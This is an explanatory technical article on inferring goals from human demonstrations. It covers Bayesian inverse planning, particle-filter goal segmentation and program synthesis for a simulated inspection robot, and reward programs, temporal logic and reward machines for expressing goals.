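# Inferring Goals from Human Demonstrations by Program Synthesis, for One Agent and for Several

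## From a demonstration to a goal: the problem and its terms

Inferring a goal from a demonstration means working out what a person was trying to achieve from a record of what the person did. Roboticists study the problem because showing a machine a task can be quicker than programming it, and cognitive scientists study it because people infer one another's goals from a few movements. Some systems represent the inferred goal as a short computer program, which a machine can then run in places where nobody has given a demonstration.

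Suppose a robot watches a person walk past a cabinet before leaving a room by the door, even though the direct path to the door is clear. The robot must then do the same job in another room, where the cabinet is in the far corner. The path it watched is consistent with two different goals. If the person only wanted to reach the door and wandered a little, the robot should go straight out. If passing the cabinet was part of the job, perhaps to check the lock, the robot should go to the cabinet before leaving.

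That track is a demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions the person took. In *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2020), an operator drives an inspection robot around a simulated oil platform. The system records the robot's position, the operator's commands (forward, backward, turn left, turn right) and camera images ten times a second. The recording does not include the operator's high-level goal, which is the purpose of a stretch of behaviour rather than the movements that achieve it.

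### What each method gives back

Several families of methods start from such recordings, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by their output.

Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. Its output is a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, such as "at this spot, bear left". It does not address the question about the cabinet. This is fine as long as the room's layout stays similar, but Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, point out that robots trained this way need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task and can still fail after a small change of layout.

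Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which scores states and actions so that the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. For the walk, the function might give a large reward at the door, a small penalty for every step and perhaps an extra reward at the cabinet. A planner or a learning algorithm then has to use that reward to work out how to move in the new room.

Inverse planning reverses ordinary planning by inferring a goal from a plan (*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, 2023). It returns a probability for each goal on a list of candidates. For each candidate, the observer estimates how probable the behaviour would be if a planner were pursuing that goal. The name comes from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), which proposed inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other.

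Program synthesis is an automatic search for a program that meets a specification, which here is to explain the demonstrations. For the walk, the search could return "go to the cabinet, then go to the door". It could also return "go to every cabinet in the room, then to the nearest door", which fits the walk just as well but would send the robot to all three cabinets in a room with three. Zandonati and colleagues infer programs of this second kind, in which the task depends on the scene. Each program is a Python function that takes a description of the scene and returns a task for a planner to solve there.

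One family of methods can be used inside another. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) recognises goals by training one policy for each candidate goal, using behaviour cloning among other techniques, and then checking which policy best matches a new path. Zandonati and colleagues score their candidate programs by inverse planning. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to what a user can learn from the method about the cabinet.

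### Why the goals come without labels

A label names the goal of a demonstration, or of part of one, such as "heading for the cabinet" or "heading for the door". With enough labels, goal inference would be ordinary supervised learning, but labels are scarce because sensors record only movement and someone has to add the intentions by hand. The shortage is worse in teamwork. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022) treats what each team member has in mind as only partly observable and laborious to annotate, and assumes labels for only some of the demonstrations. *Semi-Supervised One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2024) similarly combines a small set of demonstrations that have task labels with a large set that have none. Both fit the usual meaning of semi-supervised learning, in which part of the data has labels and the method infers the rest.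 Smith and Ramamoorthy use the term more loosely. Their system starts with no goal labels, discovers goals by clustering, and uses those goals to label the original recording. A second model then trains on these labels as if a person had written them, so it also learns any mistakes the clustering made.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Inverse planning rests on Bayes' rule, here in the form that Baker and colleagues use:

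$$p(\text{goal} \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; p(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal})\; p(\text{goal})$$

The last factor is the prior, the observer's belief about the goal before anyone moves. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal would behave this way. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the two factors for each candidate goal and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

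The prior can come from common sense or from a count of past cases. The likelihood needs a theory of how people act on their goals, and the most common one is the Boltzmann model, in which a path's probability is proportional to $e^{-\beta c}$, where $c$ is the path's cost (its length, for instance). In full:

$$p(\text{path} \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, c(\text{path})}}{\sum_{\text{path}'} e^{-\beta\, c(\text{path}')}}$$

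The sum in the denominator runs over all paths that achieve the goal. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects the demonstrator to prefer low-cost paths. At $\beta = 0$ all paths are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the paths with the lowest cost. Baker and colleagues apply the same idea to each action, while other authors apply it to whole paths.

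Suppose the walk has only two possible paths, a direct path with cost 8 and a path by the cabinet with cost 10, and that $\beta = 1$. The observer considers two goals, "reach the door" with a prior of 0.9 and "cabinet, then door" with a prior of 0.1.

If the goal is to reach the door, both paths achieve it, and the detour has probability

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-8} + e^{-10}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \approx 0.119.$$

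If the goal is "cabinet, then door", only the detour achieves it, so the detour has probability 1. Multiplying by the priors gives $0.9 \times 0.119 \approx 0.107$ for "reach the door" and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for "cabinet, then door". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "cabinet, then door" a probability of about 0.48. The observer was fairly confident that the cabinet did not matter, and after one walk is nearly undecided. If the person takes the detour a second time, the likelihood of both walks under "reach the door" is $0.119^2 \approx 0.014$, and the probability of "cabinet, then door" rises to about 0.89.

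A single straight walk to the door would instead have reduced the probability of "cabinet, then door" to zero, because no path that misses the cabinet achieves that goal. The probability would then stay at zero, even if the person had merely forgotten the cabinet that day.

### Where the evidence in a detour comes from

The detour has a cost of 10 under either goal, so the numerator of the Boltzmann formula is $e^{-10}$ in both cases. An observer who compared only the numerators would learn nothing from the walk and would stay at 0.1. All the evidence comes from the denominators, which depend on what else the person could have done. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) base their system on this denominator, called the partition function, because inference has to account for how hard each goal is to reach. They also prove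 that an earlier method, which matches the states a demonstrator visits and omits the partition function, systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy.

The same walk can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence for a goal, depending on the room. If a table blocks the direct path, the detour past the cabinet is the only way to the door. The detour then has probability 1 under both goals, and the probability of "cabinet, then door" stays at 0.1 however often the person walks that way. If the table is removed but the cabinet is moved so that both paths cost 8, the walk past it has probability 0.5 under "reach the door", which raises the probability of "cabinet, then door" only to 0.18. A detour is evidence for a subgoal only when a more direct plan would otherwise have been best, so Zandonati and colleagues include this comparison in their scoring by having their planner also generate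 strategies the demonstrator could have used but did not.

Counting the alternatives is easy in a room with two paths but harder in general. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner showed in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* how to get the likelihoods from an ordinary planner by running it twice for each candidate goal. The first run finds the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations, and the second finds the lowest-cost plan that does not. The odds of the observed behaviour are then $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first cost minus the second. For the door, $\Delta = 10 - 8 = 2$, which again gives a probability of 0.119. For "cabinet, then door", no plan avoids the cabinet, so $\Delta$ is minus infinity and the probability is 1.

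The shortcut considers only the best plan of each kind and does not add up the rest, as Ramírez and Geffner state openly. If the room has three different direct paths of cost 8, a full count gives the detour a probability of 0.043 under "reach the door", and the cabinet hypothesis rises to 0.72 after one walk, while the shortcut still returns 0.48. The gap closes when low-cost plans are far more likely than high-cost ones and each best plan is unique. The method still did well in their tests. On a block-stacking task with 20 possible target words, and with an optimal planner computing the costs, the true goal was always among the top-ranked ones. It was tied with five others on average after a tenth of the actions, and the tie shrank to about two goals after half of them. The hidden agents in that task were themselves optimal planners, which made the test easier than it would be with human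 demonstrators.

### Do people reason like this?

There is decent evidence that human observers weigh detours in roughly this way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through small mazes and asked which of three marked goals it was heading for. When the dot moved around a wall, viewers thought one of the goals less likely if the wall had a gap the dot could have used than if the wall was solid, even though the dot's path was the same in both cases.

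Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, studied a task closer to the cabinet example. Their 29 participants saw eight paths for each of several warehouse jobs and judged which items the worker had been sent to fetch, knowing that workers could also pick up extra items along the way. The answers of a Bayesian model built on the Boltzmann assumption had a correlation of 0.973 with the participants' answers. The correlation was 0.495 for a simpler model, which treated every item a worker could have been collecting as one the worker was sent for. People evidently do not treat everything on a path as a goal. However, these results describe what observers conclude in tidy grid worlds, and a robot that reached the same conclusions could still be wrong about a particular person.

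The observers could also consider more explanations than the two goals in the cabinet calculation. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a fixed goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and moved on to the next. They built a separate model for each explanation, and in the maze experiment the one that allowed goals to change fitted people's judgements best. The person by the cabinet might likewise have set out to open it and changed their mind halfway. If the only candidate goals are "reach the door" and "cabinet, then door", no amount of evidence can lead to that explanation.

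### Three questions to keep

The system can infer only goals that its language can express. Bayes' rule divides probability among the available candidates, so the result will look confident even when the right goal is missing. Adding candidates has a drawback too, because a language rich enough to express "every cabinet, in order of size" can also express many goals that nobody has.

To infer a goal from behaviour, a system must assume how goals lead to behaviour. The Boltzmann model treats a detour as a random slip. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses this model but acknowledges that it covers only unsystematic deviations, and people often deviate systematically. Elhadad and colleagues give the example of someone who always walks to the grocery through a park, although another route is just as quick. When this person takes the other route, a recogniser that assumes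 shortest paths rates the grocery and the workplace as equally likely destinations, whereas someone who knew the habit would expect the workplace. In their grid-world tests with biased walkers, policies learned from earlier walks recognised the goal almost perfectly, while a baseline that assumed optimal behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1. Learning such policies requires past demonstrations sorted by goal, which are scarce. With several people, the system must also assume how they respond to one another, because a detour may be a way of letting someone else pass. A common assumption is an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone.

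Even if the first two answers are right, the demonstration leaves open which goal the person had. Other goals, such as "keep to the left wall" and "pass anything made of metal", can predict the detour as well as "cabinet, then door". IRL has the same problem, because many rewards fit one behaviour. The increase from 0.48 to 0.89 came from repeating the walk in the same room, which doesn't help tell these goals apart. That would require the person to do the job again with the cabinet somewhere else.

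## Finding goals in one demonstration and writing them as a program

The inspection robot that Smith and Ramamoorthy built in 2020 turns a recording into a program. The task covers four numbered areas of the simulated oil rig. The operator starts in area 1, drives clockwise through areas 2, 3 and 4 back to area 1, then turns round and repeats the tour in reverse. The observer of the cabinet walk was given two goals to choose between, but the inspection robot has to find the candidate goals as well as choose among them. Later work has replaced several of the robot's parts, but the 2020 version is simple enough to follow step by step.

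Most of the method comes from *From explanation to synthesis* (Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2019). In that paper, a PR2 research robot learned to inspect four coloured blocks in a fixed order and to reverse direction when it reached a rubber duck.

### Goals as points that attract the robot

Both systems assume that at any moment a single simple controller explains the robot's motion. A proportional controller sets the robot's velocity in proportion to its remaining distance from a goal:

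$$u = K\,(x - x_d)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's current state (its position on a top-down view of the platform, and its heading), $x_d$ is the goal state, and $K$ is the gain, which sets how quickly the robot approaches the goal. In this form of the formula, $K$ must be negative for the robot to move towards the goal, so the examples below give only the size of the gain. A whole task is a series of these controllers, and inferring the goals means finding each $x_d$, each $K$ and the moments when the robot switches from one controller to the next.

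These controllers are convenient because a person can check a goal by looking at where it lies in the scene. One controller also covers the approach to a place from every direction. Burke and colleagues needed five proportional controllers to model the block-and-duck recording, while a more standard model needed 15 linear motion segments.

A proportional controller heads more or less straight for its goal, which is a drawback when the operator steers around a barrier. No single controller fits the curved path, so the system can fit it only by adding goals along the way. It then has to distinguish these from the places the operator meant to visit.

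### Guessing with particles

The model of the operator is a simple one. At each time step the operator either keeps the current goal or, with probability $p$, switches to a new one:

$$x_d(t) \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(x_d(t-1),\, Q) & \text{if the operator keeps the goal} \\ \Phi & \text{if the operator switches} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the old goal plus a little noise of variance $Q$. The second line is a new draw from a prior $\Phi$ over places that might be goals. The gain drifts slightly at every step.

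The system infers the goals from the recording by sequential importance sampling. It keeps $N$ guesses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a gain. At every time step it randomly perturbs some particles and replaces the others with new draws from $\Phi$. It then weights each particle by how closely its controller's velocity matches the one the operator commanded. Finally, it draws $N$ particles from this set in proportion to their weights, so that good guesses are copied and bad ones drop out.

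Suppose the robot is moving along a corridor, starting at 0 metres with a speed of 0.5 metres per second. One particle has its goal at 5 metres and a gain of 0.1, and another has its goal at 10 metres and a gain of 0.05. Both predict a speed of 0.5, so they get the same weight. By the time the robot reaches 4 metres, it has slowed to 0.1. Ignoring jitter, the first particle predicts 0.1 and the second predicts 0.3. With the noise variance of 0.01 that Smith and Ramamoorthy used, the second particle's weight is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ times the first's. A near goal with a high gain therefore looks the same as a distant goal with a low gain until the robot slows down. If an operator holds "forward" at a steady speed, the robot doesn't slow down, and the inference has to rely mostly on the prior and the direction of travel.

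Smith and Ramamoorthy define $p$ as the probability of switching to a new goal, but their algorithm uses it as the share of particles that keep the old goal. Burke and colleagues have the same inconsistency. It did no harm in 2020 because $p$ was 0.5, so the two shares were equal. But someone who reused the method with $p = 0.05$, to express that operators rarely change goals, would get an algorithm that discards 95% of its particles at every step. Even 0.5 makes little sense as a belief about the operator, since it implies a new goal every second time step on average, so it is better read as a setting for how widely the search explores.

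### Keeping obstacles out of the list of goals

A new guess could be anywhere on the platform, and most positions would be useless. The prior narrows the choice by starting from positions the robot reaches later in the recording, then favouring those that coincide with something visually important.

To measure importance, Smith and Ramamoorthy first train a neural network to predict the robot's next five positions, two seconds apart, from a top-down image of the scene. They then compute how strongly each part of the image influences the prediction. Parts with a strong influence are salient, and plain floor has little influence. The system learns a program from one demonstration only in the sense that the goals and their order come from a single recording, since the saliency network needs data from several. The PR2 system similarly relied on a network trained on 1,700 pairs of images and velocities.

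Saliency is an imperfect guide to goals because a barrier in the robot's way is salient too. The network needs the barrier to predict that the robot will swerve. Burke and colleagues had warned that their prior was unlikely to help where objects repel the robot. They also shift the candidate goals slightly at random, which can move a candidate off the path and onto an object beside it.

The 2020 system therefore adds a second filter, which favours candidates close to the robot's path. Imagine a marker with a saliency of 0.6 that lies 0.2 metres from the path, and a barrier with a saliency of 0.9 that lies 2 metres from it. On saliency alone the barrier is the better candidate. After division by distance the marker scores $0.6/0.2 = 3$ and the barrier $0.9/2 = 0.45$, so the marker receives about 87% of the new guesses. (The printed formula takes the smallest of the inverse distances to the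 path, which would measure the distance to its farthest point. The accompanying text makes clear that the nearest point is meant.)

Smith and Ramamoorthy describe this as adding repellers to the method, which overstates what the filter does. The filter makes a barrier less likely to become a goal, but it doesn't push the robot away from the barrier. It also excludes anything the operator wanted to look at from a distance. If the task were to read a gauge across a gap in the floor, the closest available goal would be the spot where the robot stopped to read it.

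### Cutting the recording into goals

At this point the system has a cloud of guesses for every time step, and it needs a short list of goals. It finds them with the effective particle size, a number that depends on how evenly the weights are spread:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{k} w_k^2}$$

The weights $w_k$ must add up to 1. In an example with ten particles, the robot is halfway from area 2 to area 3, and repeated resampling has gathered most of the particles near area 3, where they all predict the robot's velocity about equally well. If six particles have a weight of 0.15 each and the other four have 0.025 each, then $N_{\text{eff}} = 1/0.1375 \approx 7.3$. When the robot reaches area 3 and the operator turns towards area 4, the particles near area 3 predict the wrong motion, and perhaps one new particle near area 4 fits. If that particle has a weight of 0.82 and the other nine have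 0.02 each, $N_{\text{eff}}$ falls to $1/0.676 \approx 1.5$. $N_{\text{eff}}$ rises again as more particles gather near area 4.

The effective particle size ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to $N$, when the weights are equal (*Learning to Bias*, 2026). A high value means that the guesses fit about equally well, which usually happens once they have gathered around one goal. Smith and Ramamoorthy write that the size is greatest when a single controller holds most of the probability, which is possible because many particles can stand for the same controller.

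A high $N_{\text{eff}}$ does not mean that the goal is right. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticizes the formula partly because it uses only the weights and ignores where the particles lie. If all ten particles sit behind the same wall and fit the motion equally badly, each has a weight of 0.1 and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 10, the maximum. According to *How to avoid the curse of dimensionality* (2017), the measure also predicts performance poorly when samples are clustered, and the inspection system relies on clustering.

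The measure picked out goals reasonably well on the PR2 recording when the guesses came from the saliency prior, but without that prior the method did not find sensible goals. With 50 particles, Burke and colleagues found a mean effective size of 32.1 with the prior and 28.1 without it. The difference in spread probably mattered more. The middle half of the values covered a range of 12.5 with the prior and 7.6 without it, so the peaks stood out better with the prior.

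The system runs a peak detector over the whole recording and keeps the most probable controller at each peak. The same area produces a slightly different goal on each visit, so the system groups nearby goals with K-means, an algorithm that assigns points to a chosen number of centres. It chooses that number by the elbow criterion, which stops adding centres when another one barely tightens the groups. Goals with high saliency become visiting goals, the places the operator meant to inspect, and the rest, with low saliency, become transit goals, which the robot merely passed through. A person numbered the clusters by hand to match the four areas.

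Smith and Ramamoorthy tested this step on recordings of the same round with and without obstacles. They found the same sequence of visiting goals in both, but different transit goals. This is expected if the visiting goals come from the task and the transit goals come from steering.

Even so, the inspection system's evidence that a place is a goal is quite different from the evidence in the cabinet walk. In the cabinet walk, a detour was evidence of a goal because the person could have taken a shorter path and didn't. The inspection system does not take into account the other paths the operator could have taken. It checks whether a controller fits the motion and whether the place is salient, so it can't distinguish a detour past the cabinet that the person chose from one that a table forced. If the cabinet happened to help the network predict where people walk, the system could list it as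 a place to visit in either case.

### From a list of visits to a program

The operator drove the full round twice. One round gives the visits 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1. The second round begins where the first ends, so the recording contains 17 visits. To shorten this list, the system looks for repeated stretches, which become loops, and for palindromes, which read the same in both directions and arise whenever a robot retraces its steps.

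After the first visit to area 1, the other 16 visits consist of one stretch of eight performed twice: 2, 3, 4, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1. The first seven of those eight are a palindrome with area 1 in the middle. The result is equivalent to this:

```
visit 1
repeat 2 times:
    visit 2, 3, 4, 1, then go back through 4, 3, 2
    visit 1
```

In the published program, a counter steps up through the list 2, 3, 4, 1 and back down, so each area is listed only once. A programmer can read the program in a few seconds, whereas watching the recording takes as long as the inspection did. Smith and Ramamoorthy argue that this reduces the mental effort needed to understand a demonstration, which seems likely, although they did not test it with operators.

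Burke and colleagues examine every possible repeated stretch, replace the one that repeats most often, and continue until none is left. They then do the same for palindromes. This search is feasible because the language contains only loops, palindromes and plain lists. Later systems search much larger languages, some with the help of language models. Three more recordings from the oil rig show the limits of the small language.

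In one of them, the operator had to keep to the left side of the halls. This added goals in the middle of each hall, and the robot used the opposite side on the way back. The visits no longer formed a palindrome, so the program was a plain list of 17 places. Following the list keeps the robot on the left, but the list doesn't contain the rule "keep left", so the behavior would not carry over to a fifth hall.

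Another operator went from area 1 to each neighbouring area and back, and then to the opposite corner and back by each of the two available paths. The visits were 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4, 3, 4, 1. The system found the palindrome 4, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4 in the middle, but it begins halfway through the trip to area 4 and ends partway through the last trip to area 3. The program therefore reproduces the drive but divides it at places that meant nothing to the operator, and someone who wanted to remove one trip would first have to separate the trips. The program also uses a counting loop for the visits 1, 2, 1, which would have been shorter as three separate commands. In the third recording, where the operator repeated two trips to the opposite corner, the loop and the palindromes did match the trips.

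The number of repetitions is a more basic problem. The main program contains "repeat 2 times" because the operator drove two rounds, but the recording doesn't show whether the task was two rounds or a patrol that should go on all day. Burke and colleagues had written the original block-and-duck program, so they could see that it ran forever, while the program recovered from the recording looped six times and stopped halfway through a seventh.

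### Inferred goals as training labels

The inferred controllers for the visiting goals would drive the robot straight from one area to the next, through anything in between. Smith and Ramamoorthy therefore use the labelling step. Once the system has the positions of the areas, it can cut any recording at each arrival and label the segments. For example, the segment between reaching area 2 and reaching area 3 is labelled "goal 2 to goal 3".

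They did this for five demonstrations of the same round with different obstacle layouts, which gave about 11,000 pairs of inputs and later positions, or roughly 18 minutes of driving at ten recordings a second. They trained a separate neural network for each label. One round contains eight different transitions, so an even split would give each network about 1,400 pairs. Each network takes a small top-down image centred on the robot and the robot's current velocities, and predicts its positions up to five seconds ahead. A conventional feedback controller steers towards the predicted position, and the cycle repeats until the robot reaches its goal.

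The labels prevent a network from being trained on conflicting examples. An operator may drive down the same hall in two recordings, then turn left in one and right in the other. Without labels, a single network trained on both would get two different answers for the same input. With labels, a different network learns each turn. The small image also helps because it makes the prediction depend on nearby obstacles rather than on the layout of the whole platform.

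Smith and Ramamoorthy call this model predictive control, a term that usually refers to choosing actions by optimising over predicted outcomes. The method they describe is closer to behaviour cloning within each leg of the tour, since the network copies how the operator got from area 2 to area 3. The inferred goals determine which network is used.

In *Hybrid system identification using switching density networks*, Burke and Hristov (2019) instead trained one network to jointly find the switching controllers, their goals and the image classifiers that recognise those goals. Such networks can be difficult to train, so Burke and Hristov had to add a term to the training objective to keep training stable.

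### How well it worked

Because each transition has its own network, a programmer can write new routes by calling the networks in a new order. Smith and Ramamoorthy wrote a program that sends the robot from area 1 through area 2 to area 3. If too much time has passed when the robot arrives there, it continues to area 4 and stops. Otherwise, it goes back. A comment in the program gives the number of repetitions as three, but the Python command beside it produces two. This trivial mistake shows an advantage of writing behaviour as a program, since a reader can find it in one line.

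Such programs have two limits. Smith and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that a network used outside the conditions of its training produces undefined behaviour. They also state that one controller can follow another only if the demonstration contained that switch, although their example requires only that the previous controller ended where the next one begins. The difference matters for their own program, which includes a command to return from area 3, because in the main demonstration the robot never turns back there and always continues to area 4. The published image of the run ends when the program first reaches that command, so it omits the one manoeuvre that would have shown which version of the rule is right.

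They also compared the system with the earlier PR2 method on the same recordings. The earlier method placed some goals away from the path and some on top of walls and obstacles. Its controllers drove the robot in straight lines between these goals, and the robot could not finish a cycle. With the new system, the goals lay closer to the path and the robot finished a cycle.

This is good evidence that the older method does not suit rooms full of obstacles. It is weaker evidence for any particular improvement, because the new system changed both how goals are found and how the robot drives, and no run combined the new goals with the old controllers. According to the paper, a proportional controller could not have got round a barrier even with correctly placed visiting goals.

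The most interesting test used an obstacle layout that the networks had not been trained on. The new system completed a cycle there, while the old one failed at an obstacle. But both systems had inferred their goals from a demonstration in that same scene, so only the driving was new, and the four areas had not moved. In the cabinet example, this would be like moving the table but leaving the cabinet in place. The PR2 system had gone further in this one respect. It used networks to locate its goals in camera images, so the robot could still visit the blocks in the original order after Burke and colleagues rearranged them.

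All these results are pictures of individual runs. Smith and Ramamoorthy give no success rates, so the results show that the method can work in this simulation but not that it works reliably.

The networks were also used to explain the robot's behaviour. The system covers one patch of the input image at a time, measures how far the predicted path moves, and highlights the objects that made the largest difference. An operator can also edit the image to see what would have happened in another situation. In one case a green barrier blocked a passage, and the network predicted a U-turn, as the operator had always made there. When the barrier was erased from the image, it predicted that the robot would drive on. This is decent evidence that the barrier caused the predicted turn, but only indirect evidence about the operator. Smith and Ramamoorthy call it an educated guess when the method is applied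 to human driving. They developed the idea of editing images further in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control* (2020), testing it in the simulated rig and on a physical robot that reached for targets.

### What later systems do instead

The 2020 system makes a single pass and never revises its goals. *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a loop instead. For a car approaching a stop sign, for example, the system starts with a crude program. It uses particles to guess whether the driver was accelerating, holding speed or braking at each moment, then searches for a program that would make those guesses likely. It repeats these two steps, with each better program leading to better guesses, and the loop settled in fewer than ten rounds on every task.

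On five simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, plus human recordings of two of them, the learned programs chose the right action label 95% of the time on average and completed the task in 90% of runs. A version that stopped after one pass matched the recorded controls less well than the full loop, with an average log-likelihood of −1.22 against −0.33 (higher is better). Most of the demonstrations came from programs that Xin and colleagues had written, which favors a method that searches for programs. The labels name actions such as braking rather than goals, so the results support the loop more than they support a way of finding goals.

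In more recent robotics work, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, replaces the clustering and the separate networks. *InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) gives such a model a written description of the task. The model lists the likely movements, such as closing the gripper or lifting, and matches them to the recording using gripper signals and the main direction of motion. Its cuts differed from manual ones by about 0.3 seconds on average. This method is much more convenient than particles and peaks, but it needs someone to describe the task in words first, which gives it information that the 2020 system had to work out.

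A single policy then learns all the labelled movements. When told to perform one of them, it stopped at the right point in all 16 trials, whereas a policy trained on uncut recordings carried on with the rest of the task every time. Wang and colleagues also chained 14 movements with 80% success without a demonstration of the whole chain. *RoboDuo* (2026) also trains a policy on clips that each contain one complete skill. If a check finds that the robot's first attempt has failed, a program calls this policy to finish the job.

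Even with these changes, a controller still works reliably only from certain starting states. Wang and colleagues trained a robot to open a drawer, and in training its movement towards the handle always began with the drawer closed. When they started the same movement with the drawer open, the gripper still reached the handle, but the robot could fail to detect that the movement was finished and push the drawer partly or completely shut. They had to add a separate check by the vision-language model to determine when the robot should stop.

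## What a goal can be written as: rewards, temporal rules, automata and programs

The inspection robot's language of lists, loops and palindromes could not express a rule such as "keep left". Richer languages can express more, but their users must supply a vocabulary of events, extra demonstrations or more computing time.

### One errand in four languages

Suppose an office robot has to fetch coffee and then deliver the mail, which it carries from the start. The two relevant events are "coffee", when the robot picks up a cup, and "mail", when it puts the letters in the tray.

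An ordinary reward function, which scores only the current state and action, is a poor fit for this errand. If it gives a reward at the mail tray, the robot gets that reward whether or not it has fetched the coffee. If it also gives a reward at the coffee machine, the robot can collect it again and again. Unless the state happens to record what the robot has already done, the reward has to depend on the past. A reward program can look it up:

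```
reward(history, event):
    if event is "mail" and "coffee" is in history:
        return 1 and end the task
    otherwise return 0
```

Temporal logic turns the same condition into a formula, in which $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually" and $\wedge$ means "and":

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{mail})$$

In words, the robot picks up coffee at some point and later delivers the mail. A formula like this is either true or false of a whole history.

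A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that changes state when events happen and gives a reward with each change. The errand needs three states:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | mail | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (coffee fetched) | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (coffee fetched) | mail | $u_2$ (finished) | 1 |

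*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that each state of a reward machine records how far the robot has got towards the goal. Once the robot's policy takes both its location and the machine's state as input, standard reinforcement learning algorithms work again.

The last form is a behaviour script:

```
go to the coffee machine
pick up a cup
go to the mail tray
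deliver the mail
```

A script lists what to do but not what counts as success. If a colleague hands the robot a cup in the corridor, the reward machine moves to $u_1$ and the robot can go straight to the tray, whereas a robot following the script still goes to the coffee machine. But a script, such as the inspection robot's list of visits, is the easiest form to get from a recording, and scripts can also describe how other agents behave.

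Reward programs, formulas and reward machines overlap a good deal. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) shows that an automaton can be written as a reward program that keeps the current state in a variable. Not every reward program can be written as an automaton, because programs can count without a fixed limit. "Bring one cup for each person in the meeting" is a short loop in a program. A reward machine needs a separate state for each number of cups still missing, so a machine built for meetings of up to six people has no state for seven missing cups.

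### What one demonstration leaves open

A person fetches coffee and then delivers the mail, once. The recording fits the goal "coffee, then mail", but it also fits three others. The table gives each goal's formula and the histories that satisfy it.

| Goal | Formula | Coffee, then mail (the demonstration) | Mail, then coffee | Mail alone | Coffee alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then mail | $\mathbf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{mail})$ | yes | no | no | no |
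| Both, in any order | $\mathbf{F}\,\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{mail}$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mail only | $\mathbf{F}\,\text{mail}$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Coffee only | $\mathbf{F}\,\text{coffee}$ | yes | yes | no | yes |

A learner that only checks whether the demonstration satisfies a formula has no basis for preferring one row to another. Inverse planning does better because it considers what else the person could have done. Suppose the person starts at a desk, with the coffee machine 3 metres to the left and the mail tray 3 metres to the right. The cost is the distance walked, which is 3 for one place and 9 for both, in either order. With $\beta = 1$, equal priors and the four histories in the table as the only options, "coffee, then mail" gets a probability of 0.66 and "both, in any order" gets 0.33. The two single errands get less than 0.002 each, because a person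 with only one errand would rarely walk the extra 6 metres.

The result depends on the floor plan. If the coffee machine stands halfway along a 6-metre walk to the tray, the probabilities become 0.40 for "coffee, then mail", 0.38 for "both, in any order", 0.20 for "mail only" and 0.02 for "coffee only". In that office, anyone who wanted both would have picked up the coffee first, so the order is hardly evidence that the goal requires it. Asking the person might immediately settle which goal they had.

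### Filling the holes in a reward program

In Zhou and Li's method, an engineer writes a partial program, called a sketch, which names the events that matter but leaves their rewards blank. The learner then uses the demonstrations to choose numbers for those rewards.

In Zhou and Li's simplest task, an agent in a small grid world picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal tile. The sketch has five holes, including one for picking up the key and one for dropping it. Poorly chosen values can reward an agent for repeating actions instead of finishing the task. In the coffee errand, suppose the robot gets 0.5 for picking up a cup, −0.2 for putting it down and 1 for finishing. It gains 0.3 each time it picks the cup up and puts it down, so four rounds earn 1.2, more than it would get for delivering the mail. Zhou and Li describe the same loop with the key. To help prevent such loops, they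 let the engineer add constraints, for example that no event may earn more than reaching the goal and that dropping an unused key must carry a penalty.

The demonstrations do not contain any rewards, so the learner has to work backwards from behaviour. It keeps a probability distribution over values for the holes and repeats the following steps:

1. It takes the most likely values, completes the program with them and uses its rewards to train an agent.
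2. It records what the agent does and draws a number of other candidate programs from the distribution.
3. It trains a neural network to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's.
4. It shifts the distribution towards programs whose preferred behaviour the network mistakes for the expert's, with a penalty for violating the engineer's constraints.

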